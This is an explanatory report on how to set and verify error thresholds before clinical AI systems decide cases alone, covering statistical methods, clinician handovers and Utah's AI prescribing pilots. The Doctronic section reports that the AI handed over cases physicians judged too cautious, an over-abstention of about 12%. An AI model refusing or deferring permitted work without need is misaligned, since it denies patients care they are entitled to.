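|---|---|
| Kind of case | Adults with a sore throat and no trouble breathing; the system decides whether they need an appointment that day |
| Highest selective risk | Serious errors in fewer than 1% of the decisions the system makes alone |
| Lowest useful coverage | The system decides at least half of the messages |
| Limits for patient groups | The same 1% limit for patients over 65 and for those with weakened immune systems, each tested separately |
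| Confidence level | 95% |

The confidence level describes how strict the test is, not the system's confidence in its answers. At 95%, a system whose true error rate is 1% or more has at most a one in twenty chance of passing. The minimum coverage prevents a system from passing by deciding only a few easy cases. Ye and colleagues similarly think researchers should report coverage at a target error rate, broken down by patient group.

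### Reading a risk–coverage curve

A hospital can read possible cut-offs from a risk–coverage curve. The curve in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026), which covers 1,218 test prompts, includes these points.

| Coverage | Answers accepted | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% |
| 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% |

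Handing the least confident fifth of the answers to a clinician removes 64 of the 89 errors. A user who tolerates a 3% error rate could accept 80% of the answers. A user who tolerates only 1% would have to accept a smaller share, somewhere between 35% and 80%, and if that coverage is below the minimum, the system isn't ready. The area under the curve is less useful here because it weights coverages that nobody would use as heavily as the one that matters.

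Some systems have no adjustable cut-off because their developers trained them to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) proposes comparing such a system with an adjustable one at matched coverage. If the trained system answers 60% of the questions, the tester adjusts the other system's cut-off until it also answers 60%, then compares their error rates.

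A good point on the curve is only a candidate for the cut-off. Anyone who picks the last error-free point after seeing the curve, here at 427 answers, has partly picked a lucky one. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports brain scan classifiers that were right about 96% of the time on all cases and 98% after they handed over the least certain 5%. The paper rightly calls this a candidate operating point and not a validated rule, because nobody had tried it on unusual or degraded scans.

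### Choosing a cut-off and confirming it

The simplest safeguard is to choose the cut-off on one set of cases, keep it fixed, and run the system once on a second set. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on a small model that a hospital can run on its own computers. After making a diagnosis, the model rates whether the evidence is sufficient, without seeing that diagnosis.

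The researchers randomly split each dataset into calibration cases and test cases 200 times. Using thresholds fixed in advance, they let the system decide the half of the cases with the highest ratings only if the calibration cases showed, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of those diagnoses would be right. If the system failed, they tried again using agreement among five runs. If that failed too, every case went to a clinician.

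| Dataset | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, top-rated half | Splits in which a single run passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven common emergencies | 84.0% | 98.9% | 98% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 81.5% | 96.7% | 17.5% |
| Liver cancer | 92.3% | 98.9% | 28% |
| Cases from many specialties | 48.2% | 55.5% | 0%, even with a 90% target |

On abdominal pain, the system usually failed the approval rule even though its accuracy was above the target. It decided 150 of the 300 calibration cases. The study's formula allows at most three errors in 150 cases, but a system with a 3.3% error rate makes about five. Requiring five runs to agree raised accuracy to 99.0%, and the system then almost always passed, but this took about five times as much computation. In 7 of the 200 splits, the rule approved the system, but its accuracy on the test cases then fell below 95%.

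The liver cancer system had only 120 calibration cases and decided 60, so a single error was enough to fail it. Its low pass rate therefore reflects a shortage of cases more than a weak model. There is still reason to doubt the model, because every case it accepted had the more common of two cancers, and a simple search for cancer terms in the radiology reports was as accurate overall.

A 5% error rate would be too high for many autonomous decisions, but Qiu and colleagues couldn't reliably certify a lower one. With a target of 98%, a system deciding 150 cases must get all of them right, and the rule sent every case to clinicians in more than 85% of splits on both the emergency and the abdominal pain cases. They also tried choosing the cut-off with the highest coverage on the calibration cases, but systems using that cut-off missed the target on the test cases much more often.

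### Cut-offs with a statistical guarantee

Searching for a good cut-off is safe if the method allows for the search. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, start by assuming that every cut-off is unsafe and keep only those for which the data make this implausible. In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Before looking at the data, list the possible cut-offs from strictest to loosest.
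2. For the strictest, count the errors among the cases the system would decide.
3. Calculate how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were exactly at the limit.
4. If this probability is 5% or less, the cut-off passes, and the next one gets the same test. Stop at the first failure and use the last cut-off that passed.

The table works through an invented example with 1,000 calibration cases and a limit of 2%.

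| Confidence cut-off | Cases decided | Errors | Error rate | Probability of so few errors if the true rate is 2% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 1 | 0.3% | 1.7% | Pass |
| 97% | 500 | 4 | 0.8% | 2.8% | Pass |
| 95% | 700 | 9 | 1.3% | 10.7% | Fail |

The clinic would use the 97% cut-off and hand over half of its cases. The 95% cut-off also had an error rate below the limit, but a system with a true error rate of 2% would do that well about one time in nine. Because the cut-offs are tested in a fixed order and testing stops at the first failure, the chance of choosing an unsafe one is at most 5%, however many are on the list.

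*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction to give a different guarantee. For autonomous decisions, the developer picks the loosest cut-off that keeps (wrong decisions + 1) ÷ (calibration cases + 1) at or below the limit. With 384 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the system may make up to 18 wrong decisions on those cases.

This guarantee holds only on average over many repetitions of the whole procedure, and a hospital gets only one. In a test on images of bowel polyps, the researchers set a limit of 10% on the share of polyp tissue the system missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many splits must have exceeded 10%.

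The guarantee also covers wrong decisions as a share of all cases, including those that go to a clinician. *RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a system that screens photographs of the retina for many diseases. It counted a decision as unsafe if the system missed a disease or wrongly judged the eye normal or abnormal. With a limit of 5%, the system decided 37.7% of the test images alone, and unsafe decisions made up 5.5% of all the images, close to the limit. But dividing 5.5 by 37.7 gives a selective risk of 14.6%, which means that about one in seven of the decisions the system made alone was unsafe. When *RetinaGuard* used Learn then Test to limit the selective risk itself, it could certify, with 90% confidence, only that the risk was below 20% at a coverage of 44.8%.

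A developer can't directly apply conformal risk control to selective risk, because the method requires that a stricter cut-off never makes the measured error worse. If a stricter cut-off sends 50 right answers and no wrong ones to a clinician, selective risk can rise from 2 in 100 to 2 in 50. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) discusses replacing the error at each cut-off with the worst error at any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system more cautious than necessary. Learn then Test is the more natural choice for a readiness threshold stated as a selective risk.

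### How many cases a test needs

If a system makes serious errors in 1% of its decisions, the chance that it makes none in n decisions is 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. A system that makes 299 autonomous decisions without a serious error has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below 1%. At 70% coverage, it needs about 427 cases to reach 299 decisions. Showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 2,995 decisions without a serious error, or nearly 4,300 cases.

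A test that allows no errors will reject many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of making 299 decisions without an error. A larger test can allow a few errors, as long as the hospital sets the number in advance.

| Errors allowed | Decisions needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed at 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 427 |
| 1 | 473 | 676 |
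| 2 | 628 | 897 |
| 3 | 773 | 1,104 |

With 773 decisions and three errors allowed, the same system would pass about 46% of the time, and a system with a 0.1% error rate would pass 99% of the time.

Few current benchmarks are large enough for this. CliniCARE-Bench has 750 cases, but only 30 for each kind of decision. Even 30 correct answers out of 30 would show only that a system's error rate for that decision was below 9.5%. Repeating cases doesn't help much. The emergency simulation by Meincke and colleagues produced 240 runs from only four patients, and a system that handles those four well may still fail with others.

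The test needs even more cases if the limit applies only to urgent patients. To show that a triage system misses fewer than 1% of them, a tester needs 299 urgent patients and no misses. If 5% of a clinic's patients are urgent, the tester would have to collect about 6,000 unselected cases to find that many. Developers can reduce the work by adding urgent cases to the test, but those cases should be as hard to recognise as the clinic's own.

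### Limits for each patient group

A system can meet an overall error limit and still have a high error rate in a small group. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on general multiple-choice questions with a limit of 10%. When the mix of questions shifted, the error rate under a single overall cut-off exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. Separate cut-offs for each topic and level of difficulty removed the violations on one question set for two of the three models, but lowered coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points.

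Testing several groups also gives a system more chances to pass by luck. If a hospital wants 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% in all five patient groups, the usual correction is to test each group at 99% confidence. Each group then needs 459 error-free decisions instead of 299, for a total of 2,295.

Small groups may never supply enough cases. If a group makes up 2% of patients, a hospital with 70% coverage would need over 21,000 cases to collect 299 autonomous decisions about that group. The hospital could pool results with other hospitals, or it could hand over every patient in the group to a clinician until it has enough evidence. Handing them over is safe where clinicians have time, but people with rare conditions or from small minorities would then be the last to benefit from autonomy.

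### Choosing the standard of comparison

The limit on serious errors can be set in four main ways. An absolute limit, such as 1%, is the easiest to test and doesn't depend on which clinicians took part in a study. But if local clinicians make serious errors in 5% of the same cases, a 1% limit would reject a system that makes them in 2%, and patients would go on receiving worse care. If the clinicians make them in only 0.3% of cases, the same limit would accept a system that makes them three times as often.

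A comparison with the average clinician avoids this, and it seems fair because patients rarely choose who is on duty. But the result depends on how the study measures clinicians. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review of AI systems that read mammograms. The systems did clearly better than radiologists reading a test set for a study, but about as well as the original readings from real screening programmes. A developer could therefore make its system look better by choosing a test-set study.

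Critics can add that clinicians make different mistakes from one another, while one system repeats the same mistake in every hospital that uses it. This is a good argument for a stricter standard, at least for errors that could stay hidden for years.

The strictest comparison is with the best clinician. Its supporters argue that because software can be copied, there is no reason to settle for copying a mediocre performer. One of the mammography systems in *ESR Essentials* did better than 61% of 101 radiologists, so it would pass a comparison with the average radiologist but fail this one. However, very few patients see the best radiologist, so refusing the system could leave most patients worse off. The standard is also hard to measure, because the top score among 101 radiologists is partly due to luck.

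The last candidate is the care that patients get now, including delays and missed appointments. This standard comes closest to testing whether patients would be better off with the system, which is the question a health service faces. But hospitals seldom record how often their decisions are wrong. The standard is also lowest where care is worst, so poor areas could get systems that a rich area would reject, and keep them after better options appear.

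The most defensible threshold probably requires the system to do at least as well as current care on the cases it would take over, and to stay below an absolute limit on serious errors. The comparison with current care protects existing patients from harm, and the error limit prevents a bad system from being approved just because current care is also bad.

### Including the clinician who receives the handovers

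A hospital should care about the combined errors of the system and the clinicians, because clinicians also make mistakes on the cases handed to them. In the example below, clinicians working alone are wrong in 5% of cases. The system then decides 70% of the cases, and the clinicians keep the harder 30%.

| Who decides | Cases | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
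| System, on the cases it keeps | 700 | 1% | 7 |
| Clinicians, on the handovers | 300 | 8% | 24 |
| System and clinicians together | 1,000 | 3.1% | 31 |

The arrangement prevents 19 errors per 1,000 cases. This gain disappears if clinicians make 43 errors on the 300 handovers, an error rate of 14.3%.

The example also shows why the system and the clinicians should be compared on the same cases. Suppose the clinicians' error rate on the 300 harder cases had been 8% all along. They would have made 24 of their 50 errors on those cases and the other 26 on the 700 easier ones, a rate of 3.7%. A system with a selective risk of 4% would look better than the clinicians' average of 5%, but it would make 28 errors on the 700 easier cases, two more than the clinicians made.

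Konuk, Welch and colleagues, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, adapted the risk–coverage curve to count errors by both the AI and the doctors. They used ultrasound images of ovarian tumours from 3,652 patients, with readings by 66 doctors. An ordinary risk–coverage curve leaves out the cases the AI hands over, so handing over everything can look best. The joint curve has a lowest point, beyond which handing over more cases increases the total error.

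Every combination of AI and doctors did better than either alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, combining them raised the F1 score, a measure that balances missed cancers against false alarms, by about 4% and reduced the doctors' time by 75%. The best coverage ranged from 60% for one method of measuring uncertainty to 95% for another. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers reported each system at the cut-off that worked best on the test cases. The doctors had read the images independently, so the study could not measure how receiving only the difficult cases would affect them.

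Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed having an AI system decide the mammograms it is sure about and radiologists read the rest. Radiologists would then see fewer plainly normal images and a higher proportion of doubtful ones. If the hospital cut its staff to match the smaller number of cases, each radiologist would read as many images as before, and nearly all of them would be hard.

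*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) builds fatigue into a model for deciding who should take each case. It assumes that people improve as they warm up and then decline as they tire. It cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when 50 is typical. The paper tested its method in a simulation, so it offers a way to plan for fatigue but doesn't measure how much fatigue handovers cause.

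The mix of cases handed to clinicians can matter as well as the number. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined three handover rules on chest X-rays, few of which showed a collapsed lung. When the system decided 90% of the images itself, the 10% it handed over included 38–48% of the collapsed lungs. It is reassuring that these dangerous cases reach a clinician, but the clinician then sees a very different mix of images than usual.

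In a test of whether a skewed mix of cases affects people, 226 members of the public sorted pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. When 90% of the pictures were smooth, participants recognised 62% of the smooth ones, compared with 72% when the mix was even. They may have doubted themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. Radiology is a very different task, and experts might be less suggestible, but telling clinicians what mix to expect would take little effort.

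Clinicians may also be swayed by the system's suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a study in *Radiology* in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases with advice from an LLM. Readers made better use of the advice when the model's confidence was high. But a better-written rationale raised the odds that they accepted a wrong suggestion by 71%. In one case, the model confused a tumour of the lung lining with a different cancer and gave a persuasive explanation, and four of five readers accepted its diagnosis. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

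The system is most often wrong on the cases it hands to clinicians, so its suggestions are least useful there. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) addresses this by choosing one of three options for each case: the AI decides, a clinician decides alone, or a clinician decides after seeing the AI's advice. A hospital could start more simply by hiding the suggested diagnosis until the clinician has recorded an opinion.

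A system's combined error can also be given a statistical bound, as *ConfTriage* (2026) does for lung nodules, although its uncertain cases go from an LLM to a specialised imaging model and not to a doctor. The bound is the error rate measured on test cases plus a safety margin. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, a standard margin is 3.9 percentage points. The 3.1% in the worked example would then guarantee only that the true error rate was below 7.0%, which doesn't prove an improvement on 5%.

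A trial that compares the arrangement with ordinary care is more informative because it includes the effects on clinicians. If the true error rates were 3.1% with the arrangement and 5% with ordinary care, a trial with about 1,300 patients in each arm would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

### When a result stops being valid

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the test cases. Sulman and colleagues tested a case where they don't by running their retinal system, unchanged, on photographs from a different population and different cameras. The system referred far more images than before, 87.4%, but still made unsafe decisions on 6.8% of all images, above the 5% limit. Because it decided only 12.6% of the images itself, more than half of those decisions were unsafe. Unreliable labels in the new dataset account for some of this, but a hospital that monitored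 only the referral rate would have taken the increase as a sign of safety.

When photographs were severely blurred, the system made more errors, but its average estimate of its own risk fell from 36% to 13%. A separate check that rejected bad photographs before diagnosis reduced the worst rate of unsafe decisions from 53.1% to 28.0%, which is still far too high.

A change in the patients' diseases can have the same effect even if the equipment stays the same. When Qiu and colleagues added more patients with the rarer liver cancer, accuracy among the accepted cases fell from 98.9% to 88.3%. Removing the scan results from the original records lowered it to 84.6%. Their rule worked as a safeguard when they applied it again to the altered cases. When information was missing, it sent every case to clinicians in at least 98.5% of splits. A hospital that adopts a system from elsewhere should therefore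 repeat the calibration on its own patients, and again when its patients or tests change.

When test questions leak into a model's training data, the test result is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system makes no errors in 299 decisions but was trained on 100 of those cases, only the other 199 count as evidence, and they show an error rate below 1.5% rather than below 1%. Developers often don't know which cases leaked, so the best protection is to test on patients treated after the model's training data ended and to keep those records private.

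Model updates are the most frequent change, and even a small one can matter. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (Lazem and Teahan, 2026) studied compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The study had eleven models accept or reject findings taken from patient records, then compared each compressed model with its original. A cut-off kept overall disagreement below 5%, but when one compressed model rejected a finding, the original disagreed 17.4% of the time. Another compression method made two large models produce unusable output.

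The compressed model may sometimes be right where the original was wrong, so a disagreement between them isn't necessarily an error. Disagreement is easy to measure, though, because nobody needs to know the correct answers. A hospital could run both versions on the same recent cases and ask clinicians to review only those where the decisions differ. If many decisions differ, or if some of the differences involve a missed danger, the full test should be repeated on the new version.

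Each new test should use new cases and report the number of earlier attempts. A model with a true error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 299-decision test by luck. If a developer tests 20 such versions, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

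## What regulators and pilot programmes have required

Regulators have allowed a few AI systems to make clinical decisions alone since 2018. The early ones each read images for one narrow task. The newest, in Utah, question patients and prescribe drugs.

### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it had allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. IDx-DR looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the program decides whether the disease is more than mild. If it is, the patient goes to an eye specialist. If it isn't, the patient repeats the test in 12 months, and no doctor has to look at the photographs.

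The evidence came from *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018), which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten sites. The researchers decided in advance that IDx-DR had to reach a sensitivity of 85%, the share of diseased patients it detects, and a specificity of 82.5%, the share of the others it correctly clears. A specialist reading centre made the reference diagnoses using wider photographs and extra scans that the program did not receive.

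IDx-DR achieved a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, and could give a result for 96.1% of patients. The photographs of the other 3.9% were not good enough, and such patients need to see an eye specialist instead. Because the rule for handing over a patient depends on image quality, a borderline case with a sharp photograph still gets a firm answer.

Before a small statistical adjustment, IDx-DR found 173 of 198 patients with the disease and cleared 556 of 621 without it. It told 581 people to come back in a year, and 25 of them (4.3%) had the disease. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been a few points below the 85% endpoint. The system would have failed a stricter rule requiring 95% confidence that sensitivity exceeded 85%. The FDA's decision still seems reasonable, because retinopathy usually develops slowly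 and next year's test gives another chance to find it.

For monitoring after release, the FDA requires makers of this type of device to have a protocol describing which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol helps with updates, but it would not show whether a clinic's patients differ from those in the trial.

### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report on its own only if it is highly confident that the X-ray is normal. Everything else goes to a radiologist, including X-rays that are probably normal.

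In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023) tested the AI tool on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. The tool flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal images (99.1%), whereas the radiologists' original reports had mentioned an abnormality in 72.3%. For critical abnormalities, the figures were 99.8% for the tool and 93.5% for the reports.

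ChestLink cleared 130 X-rays, of which 120 were normal and 10 were abnormal. Its coverage was only 8.5%, and its selective risk was 7.7%. The selective risk was high, even though ChestLink catches 99.1% of abnormalities, because 72% of these hospital patients had an abnormal X-ray. If only 100 of 1,000 patients had one and ChestLink performed the same way, it would clear about 253 X-rays and miss roughly one abnormality, a selective risk of 0.4%.

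Oxipit describes introducing ChestLink in stages, which allows for differences between hospitals. The company first runs ChestLink on a hospital's past X-rays to estimate how many ChestLink could report on its own. Radiologists or Oxipit staff then check its reports on new patients before it works unsupervised.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office and the agency that regulates a profession can together waive a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with possible extensions. The office's first clinical agreement was with Doctronic, a company whose AI talks with patients about their health. The pilot under that agreement opened to patients in January 2026.

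The rules are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician originally wrote it. It may not start a drug or change a treatment plan. Each request goes through these steps:

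1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records.
3. The AI asks about the reason for the drug, how well it works, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

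The AI must hand the case to a physician when it falls outside the guidelines, the information conflicts, or the patient may be having a complication from the drug. For example, a physician decides if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries and leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin, and the same memo lists a kidney test as relevant to metformin.

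The agreement set out three phases of review. Physicians had to check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy, then every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reached the pharmacy, and then 5–10% of renewals each month. The state has since changed the first condition. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to the next phase, and the office must approve the move.

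Requiring physicians to review 250 prescriptions in each drug group is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs would provide little evidence about blood thinners. The drug list has at least nine classes, so if those are the groups, physicians will review at least 2,250 prescriptions in advance. Rarely requested groups will also stay under full review for longer. One drawback is that the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients, so a patient who renews three drugs in one group now counts three times despite having only one medical history.

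The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing threshold for any of it. A pilot can therefore collect 250 cases before anyone has decided what result would be good enough.

### What Doctronic's numbers can show

Suppose physicians find no serious errors in the 250 renewals for one group. By the sample-size method for readiness thresholds, this shows only that the true rate of serious errors is below about 1.2%, with 95% confidence. If the next 1,000 renewals were also free of serious errors, that upper bound would fall to about 0.24%. Whether 1.2% is low enough depends on the drug. It might be acceptable for a hay fever spray, but at a rate just below 1.2%, a service that renewed 10,000 blood thinner prescriptions could make nearly 120 serious errors.

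Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The plans disagreed in four visits, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.0% for the true disagreement rate. The leading diagnosis matched in only 81% of visits, so the AI and the clinician often agreed on the plan but not the disease. Some diseases share a treatment, but the gap also suggests that the study used a fairly loose standard for agreement between plans. The study did not test renewals, which are a different task.

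In the first five months of Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the handovers too cautious. For every 100 requests, this means the physicians agreed with about 66 renewals, wanted more information for about 6, and considered about 9 handovers too cautious.

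| AI's decision | Physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Hand over | Agreed | 19 |
| Hand over | Too cautious | 9 |

If the physicians were right, the AI abstained on 9 of the 75 requests it could have approved, an over-abstention rate of 12%. The state welcomed this caution and told TechTarget's readers in its data sheet that it was in no hurry to make the AI less cautious.

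A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the decision appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. This is higher than the 91% from the first review, but the second review could only raise agreement, because it left out the renewals that the first physician had approved. Utah requires 95% agreement in its acne pilot, which Doctronic would reach only if the second review were counted.

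Fierce Healthcare also notes that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Utah has begun an independent review. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, state officials reported that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another.

Agreement with physicians is encouraging, but it does not prove that the renewals were correct. The reviewers judged each case from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention newly diagnosed kidney disease, the AI and the physician might both approve the drug, and the mistake would count as an agreement. A disagreement isn't always the AI's error either, since the physician may be too cautious. A better check would be to give physicians the patients' full medical records for a random sample of requests and have them decide without seeing the AI's recommendation.

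Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would reduce unnecessary handovers, but patients would then use a less cautious system than the one physicians had reviewed. Physicians should repeat some of the review after such a change.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state recommending that it suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its main clinical argument was that a renewal is a medical decision, and someone should check the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Patients who skip this check may stay on outdated treatment for years.

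The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. If the pilot missed its safety benchmarks, the office could change or cancel it. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that doctors were still in the loop and called the initial drug list "very conservative".

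This answers the call for immediate suspension, since the first phase was not autonomous, but not the board's objection to the later phases. The American College of Physicians focused on those phases in its own letter to the board, opposing any move to autonomous renewal without independently validated evidence that it is safe, effective and fair.

The dispute then turned to medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but a full record might also show falling kidney function or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. In its May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy accepted that such information matters most for long-term conditions, which are the pilot's whole purpose, but advised against requiring access to records. It argued that clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little review, and that Utah already lets pharmacists give an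 emergency refill without contacting the prescriber. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so requiring records could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office proposed that Doctronic ask each patient to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

Comparing the pilot with current care is fair, but the office acknowledged in its memo that a local pharmacist speaks to the patient face to face and may know their history, which partly makes up for a missing record. The office argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, yet in the same memo it proposed requiring recent laboratory results for two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban, and for the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel. A patient who reported bleeding, a planned operation or certain new medicines would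 go to a physician. The office also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms that denied liability for malpractice.

The pilot continued, but the board got the state to make it safer. The state later removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from the pilot and set up a working group with the board.

Doctronic was still in the first phase by August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare. A physician had approved every renewal, so the programme that the press called autonomous had not yet made an autonomous decision in the sense used here. Its original term ended in October. HealthDay reported in early November that the state had kept the programme, but the state's FAQ, still online in late November, leaves any continuation past October to the office and does not record a decision.

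### Acne prescriptions

Utah next let an AI start treatment. Since 5 October 2026, an app from Nolla Health has been able to assess adults with mild to moderate acne and choose a cream or gel from a short list of drugs. Patients fill in a medical questionnaire and scan their face, and the software scores the severity. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, told reporters that acne was suitable because it is common and relatively low-risk, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

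According to the state's FAQ, two physicians must approve every prescription in the first stage, so the app does not begin by prescribing alone. News reports describe the supervision differently. KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions* describes one physician checking each early prescription, followed by daily reviews and then weekly samples. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes weekly reviews and then monthly samples. The FAQ resolves most of these differences. The table combines the state's review rules with the patient numbers from HealthDay.

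| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 400 | Physicians review every prescription afterwards, once a week |
| 3 | All later patients | Physicians review at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

From stage 2, a patient may start using a drug before any doctor has seen the case. The decision to prescribe is therefore autonomous, even though a doctor reviews it later and the prescription carries a doctor's name.

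Some patients must never get an automatic prescription. These "hard stops" include people under 18, people with severe acne and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. The app also hands over a case if its confidence is too low, KDXU reports. To advance, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with the physicians and no missed hard stops, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreement.

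This is a clearer readiness threshold than Doctronic's, and it sensibly treats dangerous errors separately from ordinary disagreements. But 100 patients are too few to test it well. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. The test of the limit on missed hard stops is even weaker, because only patients who have a hard stop count towards it. If 10 of the first 100 patients have one and the app catches all 10, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%. According to the FAQ, a pilot needs "hundreds of cases" before it can apply to advance, which would be better than 100 but conflicts with the reported size of stage 1.

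The company also tested the app before launch. Its medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, mentioned more than 10,000 test cases in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, and NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports over 96% agreement in internal tests. A test that large would give a very precise average agreement rate, but it would not show how well the app catches pregnancy, which depends on what real patients disclose. A physician reading the same questionnaire could also miss a pregnancy.

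Nolla met the medical board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. Patients have weekly check-ins, and those who don't improve go to a clinician. A severe adverse event must be reported to the state within 24 hours and returns the app to full physician review. HealthDay reports that John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practising medicine alone and doubts that it can meet the standard expected of humans. At the time of that report, a month after the launch, the second and third stages had not begun.

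Evidence for one use should not automatically be accepted for others. Fadul hopes to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy professor who advises Utah on these pilots, warned in a commentary quoted by TechTarget about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the scrutiny the tool first received.

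### The FDA's position

IDx-DR needed FDA authorisation and a trial with preset endpoints, but the agency has treated Utah's pilots differently. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. This decision not to act for now does not mean the agency has found Doctronic to be safe.

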